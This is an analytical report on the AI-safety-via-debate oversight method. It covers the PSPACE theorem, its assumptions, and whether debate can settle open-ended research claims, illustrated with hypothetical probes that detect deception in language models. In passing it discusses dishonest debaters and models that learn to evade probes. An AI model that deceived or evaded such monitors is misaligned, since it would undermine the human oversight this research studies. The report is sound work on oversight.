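# Limits of the complexity-theory argument for debate on open-ended research claims

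## The debate game and the PSPACE theorem

AI safety via debate, proposed by three OpenAI researchers in 2018, is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one won. The method belongs to the field now called scalable oversight, the search for training methods in which limited human supervision stays useful as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

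The main theoretical support for debate is a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It shows that, under ideal play, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right verdict on problems that seem far too hard for the judge to solve alone. The theorem applies to yes-or-no problems with exact definitions, but many of the questions people most want to settle by debate do not have this form. For example, a funder choosing between research programmes in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) has to weigh claims such as "this alignment agenda will scale", meaning roughly that a method will keep working for much more capable systems. This report uses "open-ended research claim" for a claim about the worth or future of a line of research that no agreed test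 can settle now. How much of the theorem carries over to such claims depends on what its proof assumes, and those assumptions are easiest to see when the game and the proof are laid out in full.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest cases, a person can demonstrate the task and a system can learn by imitation. In harder cases, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance, such as a robot doing a backflip. In still harder cases, the person cannot tell good work from bad because the flaws are too subtle to notice. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may also be too hard for the person to assess. Someone then has to point out flaws in the criticism, and debate is the limit of repeating this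 process.

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reviews the question, answers and statements and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by helping the other. The judge's instructions can be as plain as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". Developers can train the debaters by self-play, with copies of one model on both sides, which is how the strongest Go programs of the time learned. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answers.

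All of this depends on the hypothesis that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues consider whether this holds in any particular setting to be an empirical question.

They illustrate the debate game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, because the judge might have felt sure of Bob's answer after the second statement and of Alice's after the third. The debate ends when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind.

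A debater who switches answers should lose, which looks odd because people who argue in good faith change their minds. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she should lose even if Hawaii is the best destination of all, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska and she had stopped defending Alaska. The designers care about how debaters argue at the end of training, when both already use the best arguments available. By then, a debater who preferred Hawaii would have opened with it.

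### From P to PSPACE, one move at a time

To get exact results, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that accepts or rejects its input. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a limit of n² allows 10,000 steps, which a computer can do almost instantly. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰, too many to run in practice. The debaters have no limit on computation.

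With no debate, H answers the question q alone. The problems that some H can solve this way make up the class P, which includes testing whether a number is prime.

When Alice gets a single move, x₀, H examines the question q together with her statement, and the answer is yes if there is an x₀ that H accepts. This is written ∃x₀ H(q, x₀), where ∃ reads "there is", and the class of such problems is NP. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether any setting of a logical formula's n true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Alice may have to search through 2ⁿ candidates to find such a setting, but H can check the one she proposes in a single pass.

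Suppose Bob can reply with a move x₁, which he chooses to make H reject. The answer is yes if Alice has a move x₀ such that H accepts for every reply x₁, which is written ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁). Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P. The holiday question has the same form if the judge can rank any two destinations, since it asks for a destination that the judge likes at least as much as any rival Bob names. Alice can win only by naming the best place on the list, because Bob can answer any worse place with a better one. The debate needs only two statements, and the judge compares the two places named instead of surveying the whole list.

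A further move by Alice gives ∃∀∃ and the class Σ₃P, and each additional move gives the next class up. The polynomial hierarchy is the union of all these classes, one for each fixed number of moves. The definitions also require every move to be polynomially short, a condition that is easy to overlook and that Das Gupta (2015) states in the university lecture notes *CS 2401*. Alice therefore cannot give the judge an exponentially long proof as one of her moves.

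If the number of moves is fixed, a debate has, say, seven moves however long the question is. The last step is to allow longer debates for longer questions, as long as the number of moves stays polynomial in the length of q. The class then becomes PSPACE, the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues match the early steps to familiar kinds of machine learning.

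| Moves | The answer is yes when | Class | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) | Σ₂P | games of two moves |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | games of n moves |
| polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

A machine with little memory can work out who wins a debate by trying every possible course of the debate, one at a time. It stores only the current branch and a partial result for each fork, and reuses the rest of the space. For a formula of length m with n variables, Das Gupta puts the memory needed at the order of n × m, although the time doubles with each variable. The 2018 theorem relies on the converse, that every problem solvable in small memory can also be expressed as a debate.

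PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, perfect play in turn-limited Go, and deterministic simulations that run for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of the simulated world at any one moment stays small. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, lists the question as open but remarks that the two classes seem to differ. So it is widely believed, but not proved, that debate lets the judge decide more than the judge can compute alone.

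### Theorem 1 and its proof

By Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper, for any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves solves L. In optimal play, each debater always makes the best move available, with no limit on computation.

The short proof uses a textbook result. For every L in PSPACE, there is an algorithm H and a number of moves n, polynomial in the length of q, such that the answer to q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) is true. A debate with H as judge is this formula played as a game. Alice, who argues for yes, chooses the values of the ∃ variables, and Bob, who argues for no, chooses the values of the ∀ variables. Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true, and otherwise Bob can.

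One of the two players can always force a win because of the rules for negation. To deny that Alice has a move which beats every reply is to assert that Bob has a good reply to every move. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds the same symmetry into its definition of a debate. In a small example from an exercise in Bun's notes, Alice sets x₁, Bob sets y₁, Alice sets x₂ and Bob sets y₂, each to 0 or 1. Alice wins if x₁ and y₁ are both 1 or x₂ and y₂ are both 1. Bob can win by playing 0 twice, whatever Alice does, so the formula is false. The formula yields both of what the literature calls, in the general case, completeness and soundness. Completeness is the guarantee that an honest debater with a correct answer can win, and soundness is the guarantee that a debater with a wrong answer can be beaten.

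Nearly all of the theorem's proof comes from the textbook result, and the idea behind that result reappears in every later debate protocol that narrows a dispute down. Bun's version starts with a machine that solves L using little memory. A complete snapshot of the machine at one moment (its memory contents, reading-head positions and internal state) fits in m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of the question. There are at most 2ᵐ different snapshots, and an accepting run never needs to repeat one, so it takes at most 2ᵐ steps.

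Alice asserts that the machine gets from its starting snapshot to the accepting one, and she names the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob chooses which half to dispute, and Alice names the midpoint of that half. After m rounds the dispute is over two neighbouring snapshots, and the judge checks whether the machine moves from one to the other in a single step. If Alice's assertion is true, she names the real midpoints and wins whichever halves Bob picks. If it is false, at least one of the two halves is impossible whatever midpoint she names, and Bob picks that half.

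The natural way to write this game as a formula is "there is a midpoint such that the first half holds and the second half holds". This contains two copies of the shorter formula, each of which contains two more, so after m levels the formula is exponentially long. Bun's notes avoid the doubling by replacing "both halves hold" with "for whichever half the opponent, Bob, picks, that half holds". Each level then contains only one copy, and the length of the whole formula grows only as m².

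Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea of unbounded provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to work on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and colleagues in 1981. Irving and colleagues (2018) added the interpretation of the result as one about supervision, in which H represents a human supervisor and the unbounded players represent AI systems.

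### Counting the primes up to 16

The best worked example in the 2018 paper is counting primes. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits. The fastest exact counting method the paper cites takes around 2ⁿᐟ² steps, while debate needs about n rounds.

When n = 4, the range is 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are exactly seven. In each round, she must state how many primes lie in each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

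| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 9–16 | 2 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 2; 13–16: 1 | 9–12 | 1 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 2 | 9–10: 1; 11–12: 1 | 9–10 | 0 |
| 4 | 9–10 | 1 | 9: 1; 10: 0 | 9 | 0 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

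Without the judge's four small additions, Alice could have given the true counts for the halves, 4 and 2, and kept her total of 7. Because the counts have to add up, a false total forces a false count in at least one half. Alice can choose where to put the error (5 and 2 would have sent Bob to the left), but she cannot get rid of it. If she had said 6 and given true counts throughout, Bob could have disputed any half he liked and would still have ended at a single number that she had given correctly.

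For all numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate takes about 100 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. The debaters must do the exponential work instead, because Alice has to know the true count before she can defend it, and Bob has to know the true counts of the halves to see which of Alice's counts is wrong. The theorem assumes that they already have this knowledge.

### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

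The possible courses of a debate form a tree that forks at every turn. With two possible statements per turn and 100 turns, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ endings. A full written proof that Alice wins would be smaller, because it needs only one good move for each of her turns. But it must include a reply to both of Bob's options at each of his 50 turns, so it still covers 2⁵⁰ courses, or about 10¹⁵. In the debate itself, the judge reads only one course, which is 100 statements long.

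That single path counts as evidence because the debaters chose it. Wherever Bob chose the branch, the judge can infer that the other branch was no better for him, since he would otherwise have taken it. The same applies to Alice's choices. Suppose that Alice had claimed six primes, and Bob had disputed the range 9–16 and lost. The judge would never have checked the numbers from 1 to 8, and would accept Alice's count of four there only because Bob would have disputed that range instead if the count were false.

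Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go. The best first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, yet one game between two strong players is some evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the score at the end. The same game between two beginners is very weak evidence about the opening. Similarly, how much a debate transcript shows about the branches nobody explored depends on the debaters' skill, which the judge cannot tell from the transcript.

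The paper treats two kinds of long argument separately. Many arguments are long because they branch, with considerations for and against that each bring further considerations, and a debate follows a single branch. Others seem impossible to shorten because each step depends on the one before. For these, the debaters can use the halving trick, in which one debater states the conclusion of the first half and the opponent chooses which half to examine.

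In the kind of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the judge does not need to read even the one path that the 2018 paper requires. After the debate, Alice writes out the judge's own computation on the transcript, one elementary logical operation at a time, and Bob points to a single operation whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three more bits. For m operations, that is log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. The debaters in this result are still all-powerful, so it reduces only the judge's time.

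### What the proof assumes

The argument above depends on six conditions. The first three concern the question, and the rest concern the judge, the debaters and the end of the game.

1. The question has a fixed yes-or-no answer. Complexity theorists define a problem as what they call a language, the set of all inputs for which the correct answer is yes, and Li and colleagues use this definition for debate too. Every q is in the set or outside it before anyone speaks, and nothing that the debaters do can change which.

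2. The question contains all the information needed to answer it. H receives q and the moves and has no other access to the world. The question may be too big for the judge to read, such as an image of ten gigapixels, and the debaters may then reveal small parts of it, but only if a revealed part cannot be a lie. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless, as Irving and colleagues remark, if nobody ever shows the coin. Chance has to go into the question as well. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest Alice could pick the noise so that each step looks plausible while the outcome is wildly improbable. Fixing the random seed as part of the question restores the theorem, at the price of a protocol that the three researchers think practical systems probably could not learn.

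3. The decomposition preserves truth. A decomposition splits a claim into sub-claims whose truth values settle it. Prime counts decompose by addition and computations decompose at their midpoint, and in both cases a false whole guarantees a false part for Bob to attack. When a judgement has to combine several lines of evidence, Irving and colleagues think that challenging one part of a summary works perfectly if the lines combine by something as simple as addition. They are unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

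4. The judge decides leaf statements without error. A leaf statement is the last and smallest statement in a debate, the one that the judge settles directly, such as "9 is prime". Imagine a judge who is right about every other number up to 16 but believes that 9 is prime. Alice's false count of seven now wins, since every dispute ends in a place where the judge agrees with her. The true count of six loses, because Bob can steer the debate down to 9. One bad leaf in sixteen reverses the verdict, and it would do the same among 2¹⁰⁰, because the debaters choose which leaf the judge sees. The 2018 paper concedes that its theory models judges as "limited but free of error", and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, report the infallible judge as a common criticism of the protocol. Later theory often models human judgement as an oracle, a black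 box that returns answers and whose workings nobody can inspect.

5. The debaters can find every flaw. Theorem 1 establishes that a winning strategy exists. It is silent on how anyone would come by one, and Lechner and colleagues object that existence does not imply that a debater can find the strategy or learn it. They also doubt that any physical machine, however capable, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, put the demand in concrete terms: the honest side in the original framework must be able to simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. Debaters without such powers may face an obfuscated argument, a false argument split up so that both may know it contains a flaw and neither can find it.

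6. There is a last move, after which the verdict is final. The length of q fixes the number of moves in advance, and H returns its bit on whatever stands in the transcript at that point. In the prime debate the end comes naturally, because nobody can halve a single number. The holiday debate has no such floor and stops when somebody resigns. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, Irving and colleagues write, the method is not working. They suggest measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points along the way.

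The three researchers call their complexity-theoretic arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy led them to hope that, at least in theory, debate could be limited by the capacity of the models and the skill of the people training them, rather than by the judge's weakness. They left it to experiments to test whether this holds with human judges.

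They worry most that the theorem will be a poor guide where AI systems depend on strong reasoning that is not formal, or where people cannot state their criteria for judging in formal terms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly note in the 2023 paper that interactive proofs, the wider family of methods by which a weak verifier checks a powerful prover, apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions. The claim that an alignment agenda will scale has no such definition, and researchers' arguments for and against it are almost entirely informal.

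## Turning "this agenda will scale" into a question with an answer

Theorem 1 concerns problems, and in complexity theory a problem almost always covers many questions. "Is this number prime?" is a problem, and "Is 9 prime?" is one input to it. In every case of interest, the language that defines a problem contains infinitely many inputs. Under the theorem, each language in PSPACE has one judge that must work for every input, however long. "This alignment agenda will scale" is a single sentence about one agenda, so how the theorem applies to it depends on which language it belongs to and whether it has a yes-or-no answer at all.

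### The complexity of a single question

Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size n (Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). A single question has only one size, so there is no growth to study. Suppose "Will this agenda scale?" has an answer, and consider one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything. One of them gives the correct verdict in a single step, without hearing any debate. The language that contains at most this one question is therefore in P, the easiest class in the hierarchy, and Theorem 1 holds for it trivially. Nobody knows which judge is correct, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable judge exists.

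Any finite list of questions has the same property, because a judge can in principle store all the answers in a table. Aaronson imagines such a table for conversation, listing every possible exchange of up to 10²⁰ bits with a sensible next remark for each. The table is finite but would not fit into the observable universe. Similarly, *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025) assigns perfect chess play on an ordinary board to O(1), the class of constant running time, because the inputs are bounded. Yet by its estimate, finding perfect play by brute force would take far more time than is feasible for all the computers of 2020 combined.

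Limiting the judge to polynomial time also places no practical restriction on it for a single question. A judge allowed n⁵⁰ steps on a question of n symbols may take 10¹⁰⁰ steps when the question is 100 symbols long. The limit restricts the judge only when the same judge must also handle questions of 1,000 symbols, 10,000 symbols and so on.

The theorem applies to a claim only once someone has placed it in an infinite family of similar questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow families of problems described in ordinary words, whose answers may depend on human judgement. But one claim belongs to many families, and nothing in the claim determines which to use. It could be a case of "Does detector D still work after a k-fold increase in computing power?", for every D and k, or of "Does this fully specified program output yes?" Nobody has an algorithm for the first family, so nobody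 can say which complexity class it is in. The second is in PSPACE if the programs use little memory.

### A guarantee or a guide

People have read the link between debate and PSPACE as a guarantee that good debaters and a competent judge will reach correct answers on very hard questions. They have also read it as a guide to designing protocols, since it describes a mechanism for narrowing a dispute to one small statement and the conditions under which that mechanism works.

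Hubinger's forum post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) states the guarantee most explicitly. It ranks several methods of supervising AI by the complexity classes they reach. Hubinger assumes that the human supervisor can solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it, that the trained models can be arbitrarily strong, and that the human can consult the models during training. A method "accesses" a class if, for every language in the class, the human has some strategy under which any optimal model answers every input correctly. A model that only imitates the human reaches P, and debate reaches PSPACE. The definition requires an optimal model's answers to be correct, but it does not require the human to be able to check any particular answer. Hubinger notes that debate reaches only NP without optimal play.

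One of the first replies to the post turned this last point into an objection. The reply argued that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, but debate at its equilibrium (the point where neither side can improve its play) would solve such problems, so nobody can build debaters that play the equilibrium. It concluded that the arguments for the safety of debate, which are about the equilibrium, do not show that any system people could build is safe. The objection assumes that PSPACE is larger than P.

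Another commenter thought the literal reading was wrong from the start. People can solve satisfiability problems with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, and they cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes limit how fast the time and memory a problem needs can grow with its size, while people have only a fixed amount of each. The commenter still valued the proofs, as an engineer values a proof that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited data and computing power. An algorithm with such a proof deserves more trust than one without, even though nobody has unlimited data.

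In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern makes a related argument against a different claim, that AI cannot far outperform humans because most interesting problems are NP-hard. Gwern points out that complexity results leave out constant factors and actual running times, often concern only the worst case, and don't measure the practical value of a solution. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is hard in the worst case, but researchers have found the optimal route for an instance with 85,900 cities and a route within 0.0474% of the optimum for one with 1,904,711.

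Although a hardness theorem implies little about any one instance, Theorem 1, which is about the power of debate, covers every input to a language in PSPACE, including the worst ones, as long as the debaters play optimally. The theorem is weak when applied to a research claim because nobody has shown that the claim is an input to any such language, apart from the trivial one.

Despite these objections, the result can still be read as a guide, which is also closer to how theorists have used it. In 2023, for example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to weaken the original requirement for exponentially long simulations. Aaronson defends complexity theory as a whole on similar grounds. He grants that a statement about n going to infinity need not imply anything for an n of 10,000, but he argues that the theory can still "clarify the choices", because someone who rejects its conclusion has to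 say which assumption fails. Anyone who doubts that debate can settle a research claim can likewise say which of the result's assumptions fails for that claim.

### What keeps the claim from having an answer

An invented example will make the assumptions easier to test. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, and reports whether some property is present. Suppose that a research group has built probes that flag deceptive answers, and that its supporters make this claim:

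> Probes that detect deception in today's models will still detect it in models trained with 100 times the compute.

This is more definite than "this agenda will scale" because it names a technique, a target and a factor. But some of its terms are still vague, it depends on events that have not happened, there is no evidence that anyone could show a judge, and the process involves chance. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

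The word "detect" is the vaguest. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers today and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and in the larger model it catches 80% with the same false alarm rate. It still does much better than chance, but worse than before. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 1,000 answers produce about ten false alarms and 0.8 correct ones, so about 7% of the alarms are correct. A company might reasonably say that such a probe does not work, but by that standard it does not work today either, since the present figure is about 9%. "Still" is also unclear, because the group could reuse the old probe or train a new one by the old method. And "deception" could mean false statements a model makes on instruction, or concealment it has learned on its own.

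A vague claim amounts to several questions with different answers. If Alice is right about one and Bob about another, the winner depends on how the judge reads the sentence, and the completeness guarantee doesn't apply. Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by choosing questions with known answers, so that lying means defending the answer marked wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer. It acknowledges that the judge's accuracy could not be computed on these questions.

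A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much a debater can gain by leaving a claim open. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest side won 85.2% of games with four pixels and 88.9% with six. When the liar could adapt its claim during the game, these figures fell to 59.7% and 74.4%. Identifying digits from pixels is very different from judging research claims, but a debater who has never defined "detect" has the same freedom to adapt.

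A precisely worded claim would still depend on the future. Present data and known laws settle some claims about the future, such as the date of the next solar eclipse. But whether the probes keep working depends on choices that people haven't made yet, such as how developers will design the larger models and whether their training will teach the models to evade probes. Some of those choices may depend on the debate itself. If the judge rules against the probes, a funder may withdraw the money and nobody may adapt the method to newer models, so the claim would turn out false partly because of the verdict. The theorem requires a fixed answer, so it doesn't apply when the debate can change the answer.

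### Evidence that nobody can reveal

A question can have a definite answer that nobody can give. Aaronson's example is the first prime after 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which was the largest prime known in 2011. This next prime exists and is unique, but no one would call it known, because nobody has an efficient method that provably finds it. Debaters with unlimited computing power could find it, but they could not compute how the unseen coin in the 2018 paper landed.

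Another game that Irving and colleagues built, this time for people, shows why it matters that debaters can reveal evidence. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. They may say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Suppose Alice says a certain spot is the green of the cat's eye. If this is false, Bob can reveal the pixel there and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge can treat that as agreement. One pixel can deter lies in many statements, because a debater who lies about any spot risks exposure. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play, but they left formal experiments for later.

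In a debate about the probes, the results of past tests can serve as the pixel. If Alice misstates the detection rate in an existing model, Bob can show the judge the record. But if she predicts a rate of 92% in a model with 100 times the compute, no such record exists. Bob can argue that the prediction is implausible, but the judge must then weigh one extrapolation against another.

Perhaps nobody knows yet whether the agenda will scale. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Their example is a board game that may be too long to finish within a debate of 100 moves. Alice says that the debate cannot settle who wins the game, and the two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her claim if he wins within 100 moves.

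No such contest is possible for the probes. To refute "nobody knows yet", Bob would have to present evidence that already settles the question, perhaps a detection rate that has held steady through several earlier increases in compute. It is debatable whether such a trend would justify a prediction. Irving and colleagues also warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to plead ignorance. Developers can count how often debaters plead ignorance, but they may not be able to tell when a debater should have done so and did not.

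### When chance affects the outcome

Training a large model involves chance, for instance in its initial settings, and so does the progress of a research field. The halving trick from the proof of Theorem 1 works badly here, because Alice can choose lucky events. Suppose she defends the probes with a story in ten steps, from the next experiment to the eventual large model, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The judge will find any step Bob challenges likely, so Alice wins with a story whose probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

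Irving and colleagues considered two ways for Bob to respond. He could find a measure on which the story as a whole looks wrong. For example, every uncertain experiment in it might favour the probes, when good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. The researchers doubt that such a measure always exists. Alternatively, Bob could tell an equally plausible story that leads to the opposite decision. That would show that one story cannot settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a typical story. The researchers left the problem open in their 2018 paper.

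Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a solution in 2023 that prevents Alice from choosing the random outcomes. At each step she states only a probability, say 0.7, that the next bit of the computation is 1. Isolated copies of the two debaters then each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the numbers and keeps the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.55 and 0.80, the sum is 1.35 and the result is 0.35. This is below 0.7, so the next bit is 1. As long as one of the numbers is random, the result is too, and the other debater cannot control it. Bob can stop the process at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then samples that step many times and compares the observed frequency of 1s with Alice's figure.

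This protocol repairs the ten-step story only if someone can repeat the disputed step. When the step is a human judgement, the judge can put the same question to many people. But nobody can rerun the next few years of AI research to see how often developers adopt a particular design.

The 2023 definition also covers only questions where the procedure accepts with probability above 2/3, which counts as yes, or below 1/3, which counts as no. The theorem gives no guarantee for the many research bets that fall in between. The theorem also requires that if every individual probability is off by at most some small amount, the final probability is off by at most K times that amount, for a fixed number K. The number of judgements needed grows with K².

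"A constant number" of human judgements can be very large, which is Gwern's point about constant factors. With K = 1, the formula in the 2023 protocol gives about 20 million samples of the one disputed step. This figure comes from the proof and isn't an estimate of how many samples would be needed in practice, and a version that the same researchers checked by computer uses different constants. But the theorem guarantees only that the number does not grow with the length of the computation.

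### Three ways to rewrite the claim

Gwern lists "changing the problem" among the ways around a hard complexity class. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, so the owners put barcodes on the floor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly turn the question of whether caffeine improves learning in college students into a plan: search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. People must still judge what counts as a clear flaw, but a debate can now examine whether Alice carried out the plan correctly. This also changes the question, because if every existing trial were misleading, carrying out the plan perfectly would still give the wrong answer about caffeine.

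The question about caffeine is easier than the one about probes because the studies of caffeine already exist. The claim about probes could be rewritten in at least three ways.

| Rewriting | Wording |
|---|---|
| Forecast | By 31 December 2029, a named evaluator will report that probes built by the 2026 method catch at least 90% of deceptive answers on a fixed test, with at most 1% false alarms, in a model trained with at least 100 times the compute of a named 2026 model. |
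| Conditional claim | If someone trains a model by the recipe of the named 2026 model with 100 times its compute, probes built by the 2026 method will catch at least 90% of its deceptive answers on the same test, with at most 1% false alarms. |
| Comparison | When training compute rises 100-fold, the probes will lose less of their detection rate on the same test than monitors that read the model's written reasoning. |

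The forecast has a definite answer and a date by which everyone will know it. Neither debater can redefine "detect" mid-debate, and developers can compare old verdicts with what happened to learn how reliable their judge is. But the forecast can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with probes, such as nobody training a model that large by 2029 or the evaluator closing. A detection rate of 89% counts the same as one of 10%. The fixed test may also contain only crude lies, whereas the agenda's supporters cared about deception that nobody has yet thought to test for. And the funder has to decide in 2026, but nobody can see the evidence until the report comes out.

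The conditional claim sets aside whether and when anyone will train the larger model, so it comes closer to what researchers mean by scaling. But it needs a rule for what happens if nobody trains the model. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so Alice could win by showing that no one will ever train it. People who bet on conditional claims avoid this by cancelling the bet when the condition fails, but that leaves the question without a yes-or-no answer.

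Of the three, the conditional claim can come closest to the form that the theorem requires. A training run is a computation. If the question specifies the code, the data, the random seed and the test, then whether the probes pass is a fact about that computation, and Alice and Bob can narrow a dispute about it down to a single step. However, the honest debater has to know the result of the computation. In the basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side does slightly more work than the computation itself, on the order of T log T steps for a computation of T steps. A debater able to do that could train the large model and test the probes on it. Debate would save the judge the work of checking the result, but it would not let the funder learn the result with less computation than the experiment itself takes. Specifying the training run in this detail also leaves out much of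 the original worry, since future models will probably differ from today's in more than the amount of compute.

The comparison needs no pass mark, and it suits a funder who has to choose between two agendas anyway. Some uncertainties affect both sides alike. If the test is too easy, for instance, it may inflate the results for monitors as much as for probes. The comparison also resembles the holiday question from the 2018 paper, which two statements can settle if the judge can rank every pair of options and the rankings contain no cycles. If the judge prefers probes to monitors, monitors to some third method, and the third method to probes, Bob can beat whatever Alice proposes.

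Some pairs may have no ranking. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice arguing that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. Bob then has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Two research agendas can be just as hard to compare if one is expected to produce a modest tool soon and the other a better one much later. Comparing only the loss in detection rate avoids this problem, but it ignores cost, timing and everything else the agendas might produce. It also doesn't show whether either method will be good enough. If the probes' detection rate fell from 95% to 40% and the monitors' fell from 95% to 20%, the probes would be judged better, and a funder who heard only that verdict would not know that both had failed.

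The choice among these rewritings can itself become part of the debate. In a second version of the caffeine example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the researcher ask only the original question. Alice then proposes a plan for answering it, justifies each part and carries it out, and Bob may attack the justification as well as the work. Similarly, Alice could propose the forecast as a fair version of "this agenda will scale", and Bob could object that success on a fixed test is not what the funder wanted to know. No calculation or measurement can settle that objection, so the judge has to decide what the original question meant.

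## Who decides the final statement

In Theorem 1, the judge is an algorithm H chosen to fit the problem, so it never has to work out what a question meant, and whatever it accepts under best play is correct by definition. If the debate ends with the statement "9 is prime", H can settle it by dividing 9 by 3. A debate about the deception probes is more likely to end with a statement such as "a model with 100 times the compute is similar enough to today's models for the old results to carry over". Nobody has an algorithm that decides this, so a person has to. Since 2023, theorists have represented that person by the human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it.

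### What the oracle assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 theory of debate around this oracle. In its simplest form, the oracle is a function O that takes a question of fixed length and returns yes or no. A computation can consult O at any step, and the debaters and the judge all have access to the same O.

Because O is a function, it gives each question exactly one answer, regardless of who asks or what the judge heard beforehand. But a real judge who has just read ten pages in favour of the probes may answer differently from one who has just read ten pages against them. In the model, those pages can affect the answer only if they are part of the question.

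The assumption that O is correct is harder to see because the theory defines the right answer to the main question as the output of a long procedure that queries O wherever it needs a judgement. That output counts as right even if O is mistaken. The theorems guarantee only that a debate with a few human judgements will reach the same conclusion as the full procedure with all of them, not that the conclusion is true.

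For some questions, it hardly matters that the final statement is left to human judgement. The 2023 paper's motivating example is a contract written by a language model. A court ultimately decides whether a clause allows the buyer to cancel, so human judgement helps to make the answer true. But in research, a panel may agree that small and large models are similar enough, and the probes may still fail in the large one.

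During training, when a debater consults the oracle, the model predicts what a person would say, using what it learned in pre-training and self-play. But when the judge consults it, developers ask a person, so only the judge's queries take human time. After training, the developers ask nobody and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

A later part of the 2023 paper allows the oracle's answers to vary at random, which makes it more like a group of people who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing the studies on caffeine, excludes one as clearly flawed, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters. She has then predicted their opinion correctly, but the study may still be sound. The paper leaves open what happens when the oracle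 is wrong about some questions.

### Leaf statements with and without a test

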